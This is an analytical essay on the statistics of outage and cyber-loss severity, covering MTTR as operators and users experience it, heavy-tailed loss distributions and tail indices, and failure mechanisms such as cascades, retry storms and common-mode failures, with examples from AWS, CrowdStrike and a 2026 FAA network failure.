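Users can correctly report a much longer average outage than the operator does. Brooker, in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains that an operator counts each outage once, while longer outages affect more users. Suppose a service has one outage of 10 minutes and one of 110 minutes. The operator's average is 60 minutes. If users arrive at a steady rate, eleven times as many arrive during the long outage as during the short one, so the outages users encounter last about 102 minutes on average.

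If an outage has length X, the operator's average is the mean, E[X]. The users' average weights each outage by its length, which gives E[X²]/E[X]. If X is lognormal with median m, and σ is the standard deviation of ln X, the operator's average is m × e^(σ²/2) and the users' average is m × e^(3σ²/2).

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example in which the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts at least 600 minutes. If the logarithms of the outage lengths follow a bell curve, the top hundredth begins 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so σ is ln(600/30)/2.326, or 1.29. The operator can accurately report an MTTR of 30 × e^0.83, or 69 minutes. The average across affected users is 30 × e^2.49, or about 360 minutes.

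Those six hours are the full length of the outage. Users arrive halfway through on average, so their remaining wait averages three hours, which is what Brooker's own formula gives. In the same example, the longest 10% of outages account for half of all downtime, and the longest 1% account for 15%.

Brooker chose the lognormal for convenience and doubts that it fits recovery times especially well. With a Pareto tail, the gap between MTTR and the average for users can be unlimited. A system like the Los Alamos cluster, with a tail index between 1 and 2, could have a finite MTTR and an infinite average for its users if its tail had no upper limit.

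The calculation assumes that users arrive at a steady rate and that every outage affects the same share of them, but neither assumption is true of real outages. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, began investigating a major failure at 4:06 UTC on 13 July 2020, which was late evening in the United States and early morning in Europe. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) found in *Cloud Uptime Archive* that no users reported the failure at first. Engineers identified the cause at 5:53, and user reports increased as the morning went on. If they had fixed the failure by 5:53, hardly anyone would have noticed an outage of nearly two hours.

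### Are longer outages worse?

VOID contains the largest comparison of incident length with severity. Nash and colleagues took about 7,000 incidents from company status pages, where operators label each incident by severity, and found no correlation between label and length, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One long incident, a log update at Wistia, took 116 hours but, by Nash's account, did not worry the company much.

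Nash told Verica, the company that ran the database, that people had expected the length and severity of incidents to be linked. Some thought that longer incidents were worse. Others thought that severe incidents would end sooner because a company would put everyone to work on them. Both could be right, since the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation in the data.

Cloudflare's record for 2025 fits the second explanation. Its longest minor incident, a compatibility problem with a storage service, lasted about 18 days. The longest major incident, a network fault in Brazil, lasted about six days. The longest critical incident, the failure of its global network on 18 November, lasted 7 hours and 40 minutes. The longest minor incident was therefore 56 times as long as the longest critical one. If minor incidents are far more common, comparing only the longest in each class exaggerates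 the pattern, because a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme value. Surfing Complexity also warns that Cloudflare may mark an incident as resolved at a different time from when customers recover.

This evidence shows that length alone can't be used to measure an outage's harm, but harm may still be spread unevenly across outages. Cloudflare's critical failure in November may have done more harm than the company's other incidents of the year combined, even though it was much shorter than a storage problem that few customers noticed.

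*Incidents* (2019) concludes that ordinary incidents, which happen almost every day in most production systems, can together cost much more than the rare dramatic ones. For example, 200 incidents a year at $5,000 each would cost $1 million a year, while a $5 million disaster once every ten years would cost an average of $500,000 a year. The engineer Subbu Allamaraju wrote *Incidents* after spending several weeks in late 2018 reading the records of several hundred incidents at work.

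This can be true even when lengths are strongly skewed. With Company B's distribution of incident lengths, 99% of incidents account for 86% of the downtime. But Allamaraju published only each cause's share of the total impact, not figures for individual incidents, so nobody can check how much the largest ones contributed. In the example above, a one-year record would also have a nine in ten chance of missing the disaster.

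The published shares show that impact was somewhat uneven. Over 40% of the incidents ended without intervention while engineers were still investigating. This group ranked third by impact, behind a group that caused about a fifth of the total, so it can have caused no more than about a fifth. The remaining incidents therefore had, on average, at least two and a half times as much impact each. This difference between large groups is modest, and it doesn't show whether one or two incidents had far more impact than the others.

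### What an impact record would need

An analyst can use a list of outage lengths to work out how total downtime is divided among outages, and how long a battery or backup system would have had to last. To estimate harm, the analyst also needs to know how many users each outage affected, and whether longer outages tended to affect more users.

Suppose the harm of an outage is the number of user-minutes lost, which is its length multiplied by the number of users cut off. Let the lengths be lognormal with σ = 1.25, as at Company B, and let the number of users be lognormal with a σ of 1.5, an invented figure. If ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms, the logarithm of harm has a variance of

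1.25² + 1.5² + 2ρ × 1.25 × 1.5.

| Correlation between length and users affected (ρ) | Share of lost user-minutes from the worst 1% of outages |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% |
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 52% |

Outage lengths are the same in all three rows, so the longest 1% of outages account for 14% of downtime in each. The worst 1% by harm account for 18% to 52% of lost user-minutes, depending on the row. Even when length and the number of users affected are uncorrelated, harm is far more concentrated than length, because some outages both last long and affect many users.

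VOID's result is therefore compatible with a few outages causing most of the harm. If a severity label mostly reflects how many users an incident affects, the lack of correlation puts operators near the middle row. If the label reflects total harm, an outage's length doesn't predict its harm. Each company assigns labels by its own rules, so we can't tell from this comparison which interpretation is right.

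The archive that Talluri and colleagues built comes closer to what is needed, because it records a start time, an end time and a severity between 0 and 1 for each failure. It draws on operators' status pages, users' complaints and the number of people online. It also shows how far a count of failures can diverge from a measure of impact. Between the year before Twitter became a private company and the year after, its failures fell by 43%, from 23 to 13, while user reports fell by 82%, from 1,084 to 199.

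The archive's standard severity scale does not distinguish among the most severe failures, which are the ones that matter here. Talluri and colleagues calculate severity from user reports and assign a 1 to every failure above the 95th percentile, even if one drew a hundred times as many reports as another. They designed the scale for simulations in which severity stands for the fraction of machines or requests that fail, and it suits that purpose. They also released the raw data, which an analyst could use to compare the most severe failures.

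Their records of online games contain a more direct measure. For RuneScape and several Minecraft servers, they collected the number of players online and identified failures from sudden drops. An analyst could calculate the player-hours lost in each failure by subtracting the actual number of players from the number expected at that hour and adding up the shortfall until play returned to normal. A payments company could do the same with transactions if it also counted those that customers completed later.

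To show that a few outages cause most of the harm, an operator would have to measure every incident in one such unit, including the trivial ones and the longest, on a scale with no maximum. The record would have to cover many years, because even at 100 incidents a year, the worst 1% of a ten-year record is only ten incidents. The operator could then calculate the share of the harm that those ten caused, and recalculate it without the largest to see how much the result depends on a single event.

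## How are money losses distributed?

An operator can add up different kinds of incidents, such as a long outage and a stolen database, by measuring each one in money. Insurers, banks and researchers have recorded tens of thousands of such losses, many from cyber incidents such as data breaches and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In these records, a few losses make up most of the total. It is harder to tell whether the average loss is finite, because every collection lacks some of the losses that would settle the question.

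### Cyber losses

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents, compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Most entries don't include a loss amount. Among those from 2015 to 2024 that do, the median loss is $603,000 and the mean is $14 million, 23 times the median. One loss in twenty exceeds $32 million. Based on the study's trend line for 2024, the median loss is 0.65% of the victim's annual revenue, and one loss in twenty exceeds 117% of it.

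Cyentia does not fit a curve to these losses, but its median and 95th percentile are enough to fit a rough lognormal distribution. In a lognormal, the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the losses. Here the ratio is 53, so σ is about 2.4. The fitted curve has a mean of about $11 million, and its top 5% of losses make up about 78% of the total. The actual mean is $3 million higher. If the curve fits the lower 95% of losses, the top 5% must average about $230 million, compared with $173 million under the lognormal.

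Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses insurance claims instead. Insurers supplied 69,683 US cyber claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which about 38,000 had recorded losses. Verizon added back the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, and charted 24,873 of the claims. Half exceeded $83,000, 10% exceeded $920,000 and 2.5% exceeded $5 million.

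Verizon does not estimate σ, but the same calculation applied to its figures gives 1.9 from the median and the 90th percentile, and 2.1 from the median and the 97.5th percentile. A lognormal has only one σ, so the increase suggests a tail heavier than lognormal. The mean also suggests a heavier tail. Verizon deliberately withholds the mean but describes it as a seven-figure sum, so it is at least $1 million, while a lognormal with Verizon's median and a σ of 2.1 has a mean of only about $740,000. The difference most likely comes from the very largest claims.

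Mixing small and large firms explains at most part of the long tail. Among firms with revenue above $250 million, the 97.5th percentile is 78 times the median, compared with 60 times for all claims. In Cyentia's data, losses are also more spread out among the largest firms. The 95th percentile is 25 times the median for firms with revenue below $100 million, and 121 times for those above $10 billion.

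Claims involving shared software have a far heavier tail. They arise when attackers plant malicious code in a widely used program, or when a faulty update stops customers' systems. They make up only 2% of Verizon's total and have a median of about $253,000, but the top 2.5% (about 15 of the 600 that Verizon charted) exceed $100 million. The true losses are larger, because the insurance covered no more than $100 million.

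### What the records leave out

Cyentia's median is seven times Verizon's, and much of the difference may come from how losses enter each dataset. A small loss can produce an insurance claim without becoming public. News coverage is even more selective. The Cyentia Institute compared its own 2024 incidents with those that the monitoring service Feedly had found in the media. The median loss was $950,000 for Cyentia's incidents and $28.5 million, 30 times as much, for the media incidents.

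This selection can have a large effect. As a simple model, suppose that a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to become public. If losses are lognormal with a σ of 2, the public ones are also lognormal with a σ of 2, but their median is e² (about 7.4) times as high. Verizon's and Cyentia's medians differ by about the same factor.

If true losses have a Pareto tail, the same selection lowers the observed tail index by 0.5. Losses with an index of 1.2, which have a finite mean, would appear to have an index of 0.7 and an infinite mean. This distortion must fade among the largest losses, because nearly all of them become public. Cyentia considers its record more complete for major incidents than for minor ones.

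Selection may also explain why the two studies differ on how large losses are relative to the victim's revenue. In Cyentia's data, one loss in twenty exceeds a year's revenue. In Verizon's, the largest 2.5% of losses start at about 7% of revenue for firms with revenue under $25 million, and at no more than 2% for larger firms. A manager who took the public record as typical would greatly overestimate the chance of ruin.

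Insurance claims data have the opposite fault, because they understate the largest losses. About 0.7% of Verizon's claims reached the policy limit, and for those the data contain the limit instead of the loss. Verizon considers this share too small to matter much, which is reasonable for the median but not for the tail. These claims would make up 28% of the top 2.5% if they all fall there.

An analyst who treats those limits as complete losses will estimate too light a tail. The usual estimate of the tail index divides the number of losses in the tail by the sum of their logarithms, with each loss expressed as a multiple of the tail's starting point. When a loss is known only to be at least a certain amount, the correct formula leaves it out of the count but keeps it in the sum. If 28% of the losses in the tail were at their limits, a true index of 0.86 would appear to be 1.2, making an infinite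 mean look finite.

Other gaps in the insurance data also tend to hide large losses. Many policies cap payments for particular costs, such as business lost through a supplier's outage, below the policy's overall limit. Large firms often stack several policies, each starting where the one below ends, and a record from one layer does not include payments from the layers above it. Some small losses are missing too. Verizon leaves out claims on which insurers paid nothing, usually because the loss was below the deductible, so the median across all claims must be lower than $83,000.

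Neither study measures the full economic loss. Cyentia's figures mostly cover direct costs such as incident response, lost revenue and legal settlements. Verizon's figures exclude uninsured losses and damage to reputation. They will also change as lawsuits end, because 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open.

### Tails that have shrunk

Some kinds of loss have become much less extreme. Among retailers, the 90th percentile loss in Cyentia's data fell from $147 million in 2008 to $6 million in 2024, and the median fell from $6.5 million to $142,000. Cyentia suspects that payment-card security rules and chip cards limited how much data a thief could take at once. If so, retailers and card companies limited how severe a breach could be without preventing every breach.

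The largest losses from system intrusions also shrank. The 90th percentile for all intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, a decline that Cyentia calls curious and doesn't explain. The median doubled to $1.3 million over the same period, so the 90th percentile went from 343 times the median to about six times. For ransomware, the 90th percentile rose from $5 million to $27.6 million.

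For cyber incidents as a whole, it is unclear whether the spread has narrowed. According to Cyentia's trend lines, the 90th percentile rose from $6 million to $28.5 million while the median rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million, so the ratio between them fell from 32 to 10. But when comparing its 2024 incidents with media reports, the same study gives their median as $950,000, which would make the ratio 30, almost unchanged. In Verizon's claims, the spread widened slightly, with the 97.5th percentile rising from 41 times the median in 2019 to 47 times in 2024.

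A fall in the 90th percentile may also be a poor guide to the most extreme losses, since the worst 1% of retail breaches could cost as much as ever without affecting it. Cyentia used the 90th percentile for these trends because a single year of its data has too few large losses to estimate the 95th reliably.

### Tail indices for banks and cyber incidents

Bank supervisors encountered the problem of infinite means before cyber insurers did. Banks hold capital against operational losses, which come from fraud, human error, failed systems and outside events. In a 2004 study, Moscadelli estimated tail indices from losses that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had collected from banks. According to Chen and Wang, the estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines, with six below 1.

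Only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level, so a finite mean remained possible for the other four. The Basel data also pooled losses from many banks, and pooling banks of different sizes can make the tail look heavier than it is at any one of them. An individual bank may have too few large losses to check this.

Chen and Wang report indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, from two studies by Martin Eling and co-authors. They list 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms, and values at or below 1 for cost overruns in IT projects.

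Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, found even heavier tails, with typical estimates below 0.5 for most types of cyber incident. They used an earlier version of the database behind Cyentia's study, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Only 3,792 of the database's 132,126 events had both a loss and the company details they needed. Some types had very few losses, with 39 for processing errors and six for industrial controls.

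One loss can make up most of the total in a group of about a hundred losses. The 113 losses from unauthorised data collection have a median of $450,000, a mean of $54.7 million and a standard deviation of $473 million. These figures are consistent with a single loss of about $5 billion, which would be roughly four-fifths of the group's total. Without it, the mean would fall to around $10 million.

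The best evidence for a finite mean comes from French police data. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) used 60,985 losses from complaints that victims filed with the Gendarmerie between July 2015 and April 2019. Eling and Wirfs had used 1,579 incidents from an operational-risk database. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz checked the largest 1,100 losses by hand because officers sometimes left out a decimal point, turning €500.00 into €50,000.

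The researchers' fitted curve is lognormal up to about €10,000 and has a Pareto-type tail above that, which covers the top 3.4% of losses. They estimated a tail index of 1.24, with a 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. But a standard estimator applied above the same threshold gave an index of 1.04, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 1.82, which leaves an infinite mean possible. They preferred their own curve because it followed the largest losses more closely.

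Most of the complainants were private individuals, and the data exclude big cities such as Paris, where another police force takes complaints. A fraudster can take only what a person owns or can borrow, but a company can also lose its customers' money. The French result is therefore compatible with a heavier tail for companies, but it shows that "cyber losses" have no single tail index.

### Lognormal or Pareto?

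An estimated tail index below 1 does not prove that the mean is infinite, because a wide lognormal can produce the same estimate. Most of the studies above use the Hill estimator or a close relative. An analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the losses X above it, and calculates

α = 1 / (average of ln(X/u)).

The formula gives the true index if losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, but its result depends on the threshold if the losses are lognormal. The table applies the formula to a lognormal with a σ of 2.4, the value that fits Cyentia's median and 95th percentile.

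| Losses used | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.5 |
| Top 5% | 1.0 |
| Top 1% | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.5 |

This distribution has a finite mean of $11 million, but an analyst who used the top half of the losses would conclude that the mean was infinite. An estimate as low as those of Malavasi and colleagues could therefore come from a lognormal if the threshold was too low. In their models to explain severity, they chose the lowest threshold that passed a statistical test, which was close to zero for most types. For unauthorised data collection they kept all 113 losses, the smallest being $50. An index fitted to losses from $50 to billions of dollars describes the whole distribution, so it may be a poor guide to the tail.

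An analyst can tell the two apart by raising the threshold and checking whether the estimated tail index levels off, as it should if the tail is Pareto, or keeps rising, as it should if the losses are lognormal. In Chen and Wang's data on the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the index levels off at about 0.85 once the threshold leaves only roughly the top 5% of fires. The test needs many large losses, and a type of incident with 39 losses has only about two in its top 5%.

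The bulk of the distribution can also mislead. Cyentia's losses have a bump in the lower half, which the institute attributes mainly to small accidental disclosures of data, possibly because new laws made firms report them. The geometric mean of a lognormal equals its median, but Cyentia's data has a geometric mean of $464,000 and a median of $603,000. A σ calculated from the median therefore depends partly on how many minor disclosures the law requires firms to report, which is unrelated to the largest losses.

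For Cyentia's data, the choice of curve matters mainly for losses far above the usual range. The lognormal gives a loss above $1 billion a chance of about 1 in 940, while a Pareto tail with an index of 1 that starts at the 95th percentile gives it 1 in 625. For a loss above $100 billion, the chance is 1 in 3 million under the lognormal and 1 in 62,500 under the Pareto tail.

### Blackout costs

Power companies log nearly every outage, so their records are less affected by selective reporting than cyber records are. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) uses outage records from five US utilities, covering 6 to 17 years each. Ahmad and Dobson grouped overlapping outages into events, multiplied the customer-hours lost in each event by an average cost of $228 to $370 an hour, and divided by the number of customers served.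 They fitted a Pareto tail to the most costly 10% of events, or 5% at Utility 5.

| Utility | Costliest event, per customer served | Tail index (95% interval) | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of ALEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,063 | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 144% | 4.0% |
| 2 | $1,095 | 0.73 (0.65–0.82) | 170% | 9.4% |
| 3 | $3,523 | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 105% | 3.1% |
| 4 | $1,954 | 1.00 (0.93–1.1) | 146% | 3.4% |
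| 5 | $88 | 1.47 (1.3–1.6) | 66% | 2.6% |

Three of the five indices are clearly below 1. Utility 5 has the lightest tail, probably because it serves a mainly urban area. The standard errors are percentages of the estimate. At the first four utilities, the standard error of the mean cost of a large event is bigger than the mean, even though Ahmad and Dobson assumed a maximum possible cost.

They instead propose the Average Log Event Cost (ALEC), which is the average of the base-10 logarithms of large events' costs per customer. An ALEC of 2 means that large events typically cost about 10², or $100, per customer. Utility 3 has an ALEC of 0.96, or a geometric mean of about $9 per customer.

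ALEC is stable because taking logarithms turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, the reverse of the earlier derivation. For costs above the threshold, the natural logarithm of the ratio of cost to threshold has a mean and standard deviation of 1/α, however small α is. The average of n such logarithms therefore has a relative standard error of 1/√n, or about 5% for the 384 large events at Utility 3. ALEC's relative standard error there is smaller, at 3.1%, because ALEC also includes the logarithm of the threshold, a constant.

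The costliest of the 384 events at Utility 3 adds $9.17 to their mean cost, an amount about equal to their geometric mean cost. But removing that event would lower ALEC only from 0.96 to 0.95.

If that event had cost ten times as much, each customer would have lost an extra $31,700 on average, but ALEC would have risen by less than 0.003. Because of this insensitivity, a utility can't use ALEC to decide how much money to set aside, though it can use it to see whether its large events are getting worse.

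These tail indices describe customer-hours, since the calculation uses the same cost per hour for every event. During the first day, real costs grow less than proportionally with outage length, which would make their tail lighter, while rising daily costs in very long outages would make it heavier. Nobody has estimated the tail from what customers at these utilities actually lost.

The heaviness of the tail also depends on the unit of measurement. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) counted the line outages in each event at one utility and found a tail index of 1.3. The index for customer-minutes lost at the same utility is 0.83, and a lower index means a heavier tail. An operator who counted only line outages would therefore underestimate how extreme the harm can be.

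Combining different causes can hide a heavy tail too. When Ahmad and Dobson split the large events by cause, the tail index was 0.5 for weather, 1.03 for trees and 2.51 for everything else. Weather caused only 29 of the 558 large events, so its index is a rough estimate, but it is well below 1. If these tails continue, weather will still cause most of the very largest events.

### The dispute over infinite means

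Critics of infinite-mean models object that firms and economies are finite, so every real loss has a maximum and a finite mean. Defenders reply that a finite mean is of little use if nobody can estimate it. Ahmad and Dobson tested this in their 2026 paper on SALEDI, a logarithmic measure of customer-minutes lost. They assumed that the worst possible blackout would cut off every customer for a month, and fitted a Pareto tail that stops there. They calculated how many large events a utility would need to record before an annual index had a standard error of 10%. An index that uses logarithms needs 200 events, while one that doesn't would need between 18,000 and 370,000 for the five utilities in the paper. Recording that many would take between about 450 and 5,000 years at the rate large events occur.

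Replacing the Pareto tail with a lognormal tail that has the same maximum lowers the number of events required at some utilities but not at others. The number falls from 18,000 to 800, or about 20 years of records, at Utility 5, but rises from 370,000 to 420,000 at Utility 2. The instability therefore doesn't depend on assuming a Pareto tail.

The choice of maximum also changes the mean. With Utility 3's cost figures from the 2025 paper, the mean cost of a large event is about $38 per customer if no blackout can exceed the costliest one on record. If the maximum is a month without power for everyone, the mean is about $121, and the whole difference comes from blackouts costlier than any on record.

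Setting a maximum loss makes the mean usable only if that maximum is close to the losses already on record. The table shows this for a Pareto tail with an index of 0.75. Both the maximum and the mean are given as multiples of the smallest loss in the tail.

| Maximum loss | Mean loss | Losses needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 52 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1,640 |
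| 100,000 | 50 | 42,000 |

If the maximum were 10 or 100, an operator could estimate the mean from a few years of good records. If it were 100,000, the mean would still be finite, as the critics say, but the operator would have to treat it as unknown.

Operators who cannot estimate a mean can still use percentiles, which are finite for any tail index. A bank, for example, can estimate its value at risk, the loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Chen and Wang warn that expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that level, is infinite when the tail index is 1 or below. Ahmad and Dobson accept value at risk for blackouts but reject expected shortfall. Value at risk does not measure how far losses can exceed that level, so two systems with the same value at risk may have very different worst cases.

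The maximum loss also depends on who pays. A company with $10 million of assets can lose no more than $10 million, so its mean loss may be easy to estimate. If an incident does $500 million of damage, the company's customers, creditors and insurers bear the other $490 million. They need an estimate of the whole loss, which the company's bankruptcy does not limit.

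## Why do some failures grow so large?

Loss records show that a few incidents grow thousands of times larger than the typical one, but not how. Engineers usually attribute this growth to one of four mechanisms. A failure can spread from one part to the next, sustain itself after its cause is gone, strike many systems at once, or do harm that multiplies at each step. Large incidents often combine several of these.

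### Cascades

In a cascade, each broken part can break others. The simplest model is a branching process, in which each failure causes λ further failures on average. (This λ is a different quantity from the rate of an exponential distribution.) One initial failure leads to an average of λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

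The table assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

| λ | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in 60 billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 57 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 12.5 | 1 in 125 |

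At λ = 1, the chance that a cascade reaches n failures falls as n^(−1/2), a Pareto tail with an index of 0.5. When λ is below 1, cascade sizes follow the same power law only up to about 2/(1 − λ)² failures, and larger cascades quickly become very rare. This cutoff is about 200 failures at λ = 0.9 and 20,000 at λ = 0.99.

When λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade becomes ten times as large. An operator could easily miss the change, because the share of incidents that end with the first broken part falls only from 41% to 37%.

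The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began as a slow cascade. According to the two governments' joint inquiry, three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed between 15:05 and 15:41 after sagging into overgrown trees. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its failure pushed power onto other lines, and the next two failed at 88% and 93% of theirs. Smaller lines then overloaded. After another major line failed just before 16:06, the blackout spread across parts of eight states and Ontario within about seven minutes.

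The Ohio failures came faster as the remaining lines took on more load, and a branching model with a fixed λ cannot reproduce that acceleration. Ian Dobson, who co-wrote the blackout-cost studies in the previous section, fitted branching models to a North American utility's records of failed transmission lines. He found that λ was well below 1 at the start of a typical cascade and rose in later rounds. A model that let λ vary matched the total number of failed lines reasonably well.

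The model fits the sizes of blackouts less well. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) analysed 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002 and estimated a tail index of about 1.3 for the number of customers cut off, with a standard error of 0.3. That tail is much lighter than the tail of a branching process at λ = 1, which has an index of 0.5, and they could not rule out a lognormal. The two indices could both be right, because the first is for customers and the second is for failed lines. By Gabaix's power rule, an index of 0.5 for lines becomes 1.3 for customers if the number of customers cut off grows as roughly the 0.4 power of the number of failed lines, but nobody has shown that it does. Storms can also bring down many lines directly, and an analyst who treats those lines as having broken one another will overestimate λ.

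### Retry storms and metastable failures

Some overloads persist after their original cause is gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named these "metastable failures" in 2021. The most common kind is a retry storm, in which programs that get no response keep resending their requests, keeping the system too busy to respond.

Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 700. If a customer's program gets no answer within 10 seconds, it sends the request again, up to twice. If the database freezes for 20 seconds, 21,000 requests pile up, counting repeats, which is 21 seconds of work. When the database starts working again, its answers arrive after the 10-second limit, so every request fails and is sent three times. The load is now 2,100 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing even though the freeze is over.

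To end the overload, engineers have to cut the customers' own requests below 333 a second, a third of capacity, by turning away more than half of them. Below that rate, the database would recover from a freeze by itself. Between 333 and 1,000 requests a second, it works normally until a shock overloads it. Many operators run in that range because staying below it would leave two-thirds of their capacity idle.

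This failure requires both extra load from retries and wasted work on requests whose senders have given up. If the database discarded those requests, all its work would be useful, and it would catch up at 700 requests a second.

In a 2022 study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, Huang and colleagues found that retries sustained more than half of them. They also counted at least four metastable failures among 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, over a decade.

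AWS had another such failure on 20 October 2025. By Amazon's account, a fault made one of its main database services unreachable for a little over two and a half hours. A separate system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on that database to renew its leases on them, and many leases expired. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the management system tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out, which added more renewals to the queue. The overload lasted until 5:28 a.m., three hours after its trigger had ended, and stopped only after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some machines.

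An outage at GitHub on 13 September 2026 had a similar feedback loop. Hochstein's analysis of the outage appears alongside Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage*. A job that deleted old data used up the available connections to a shared database. An automatic safeguard was supposed to slow the job when the database was under strain, but it checked only how far the backup copies lagged behind, and they were keeping up. Requests waited instead of failing quickly, and a program that creates access tokens kept retrying. The retries held the database at its limit, but the deletion job also kept running until engineers paused it, so it is unclear whether the retries alone would have sustained the overload.

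Hochstein points out that engineers tend to discover timeouts that are too short, because ordinary requests fail, but not timeouts that are too long. Overly long timeouts may cause no visible trouble until an overload, when waiting requests use up the system's remaining capacity.

### The flight-network failure of November 2026

The failure of the US flight network on 13 November 2026 also involved a flood of messages, but the evidence so far does not fit the definition of a metastable failure. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that the government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The FAA reported about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds,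 and its early findings pointed to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilised after the contractor L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites. In a metastable failure, the congestion would have continued after the block. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described a "loop of data" in testimony reported in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). That suggests feedback at the source, but not an overload that could continue once the source was blocked. Traffic records from the minutes after the block would show whether the failure was metastable.

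Officials and companies agree that the trouble began with work to replace old equipment at El Dorado, but they disagree about what went wrong:

- FAA chief Bryan Bedford blamed a bad installation. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes his testimony that a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the new router from configuring itself properly.
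- Duffy blamed L3Harris for configuring the router wrongly and monitoring the network poorly, and admitted that the FAA's own oversight had been inadequate.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Burke's report on the company's statement, *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), includes its claim that years of testing had not revealed the problem.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, replied that it had worked exactly as configured.

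These explanations could all be partly true. A device can follow its settings exactly even if those settings are wrong for the old routers around it. Slashdot's *FAA Identifies Patches for Last Week's Flight-Grounding Router Issue* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which an unnamed source said investigators had recreated the failure in a laboratory and traced it to an overlooked router setting. Duffy has since asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, so the explanation may still change.

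The old equipment helps explain why one site could disrupt so much of the country. According to Duffy, in Burke's *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026), the flood overwhelmed routers dating from the early 2000s while the newer ones kept working. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times before without problems. If each installation had an independent 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of 68 successes in a row would still be about 50%.

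The network failure lasted hours, but aircraft and crews in the wrong places kept disrupting flights long after it ended. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

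### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use 1,000 different security programs, and each program fails independently on one day in a thousand. On average, one hospital is affected each day, and ten or more are affected on the same day about once in 9 million days. If they all use the same program, the average is still one a day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in a thousand. Each hospital's program fails as often as before, so a hospital that looks only at its own record cannot see the danger.

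On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software on Windows. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Many of those computers crashed again each time they started, so they could not download a fix. Technicians had to repair them one by one, and it took CrowdStrike's customers about ten days to get 99% of the machines back online. Each repair took only minutes, but there was a long queue for technicians, like the earlier one for repair crews.

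Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion directly. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The total must be higher, because the estimate excludes smaller firms, public bodies and most foreign companies. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million after cancelling about 7,000 flights. Other airlines recovered sooner from the same update, so the size of the loss also depended on how each customer had set up its systems.

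The AWS outage of October 2025 affected many companies at once because they shared a supplier, with no faulty update on their own machines. Amazon ran several copies of a program that maintained the internet address of its database service, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. One copy ran late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the service with no address. Most of AWS's affected services took about 15 hours to return to normal. Ookla, which collects users' reports of outages, counted more than 17 million reports involving over 3,500 companies.

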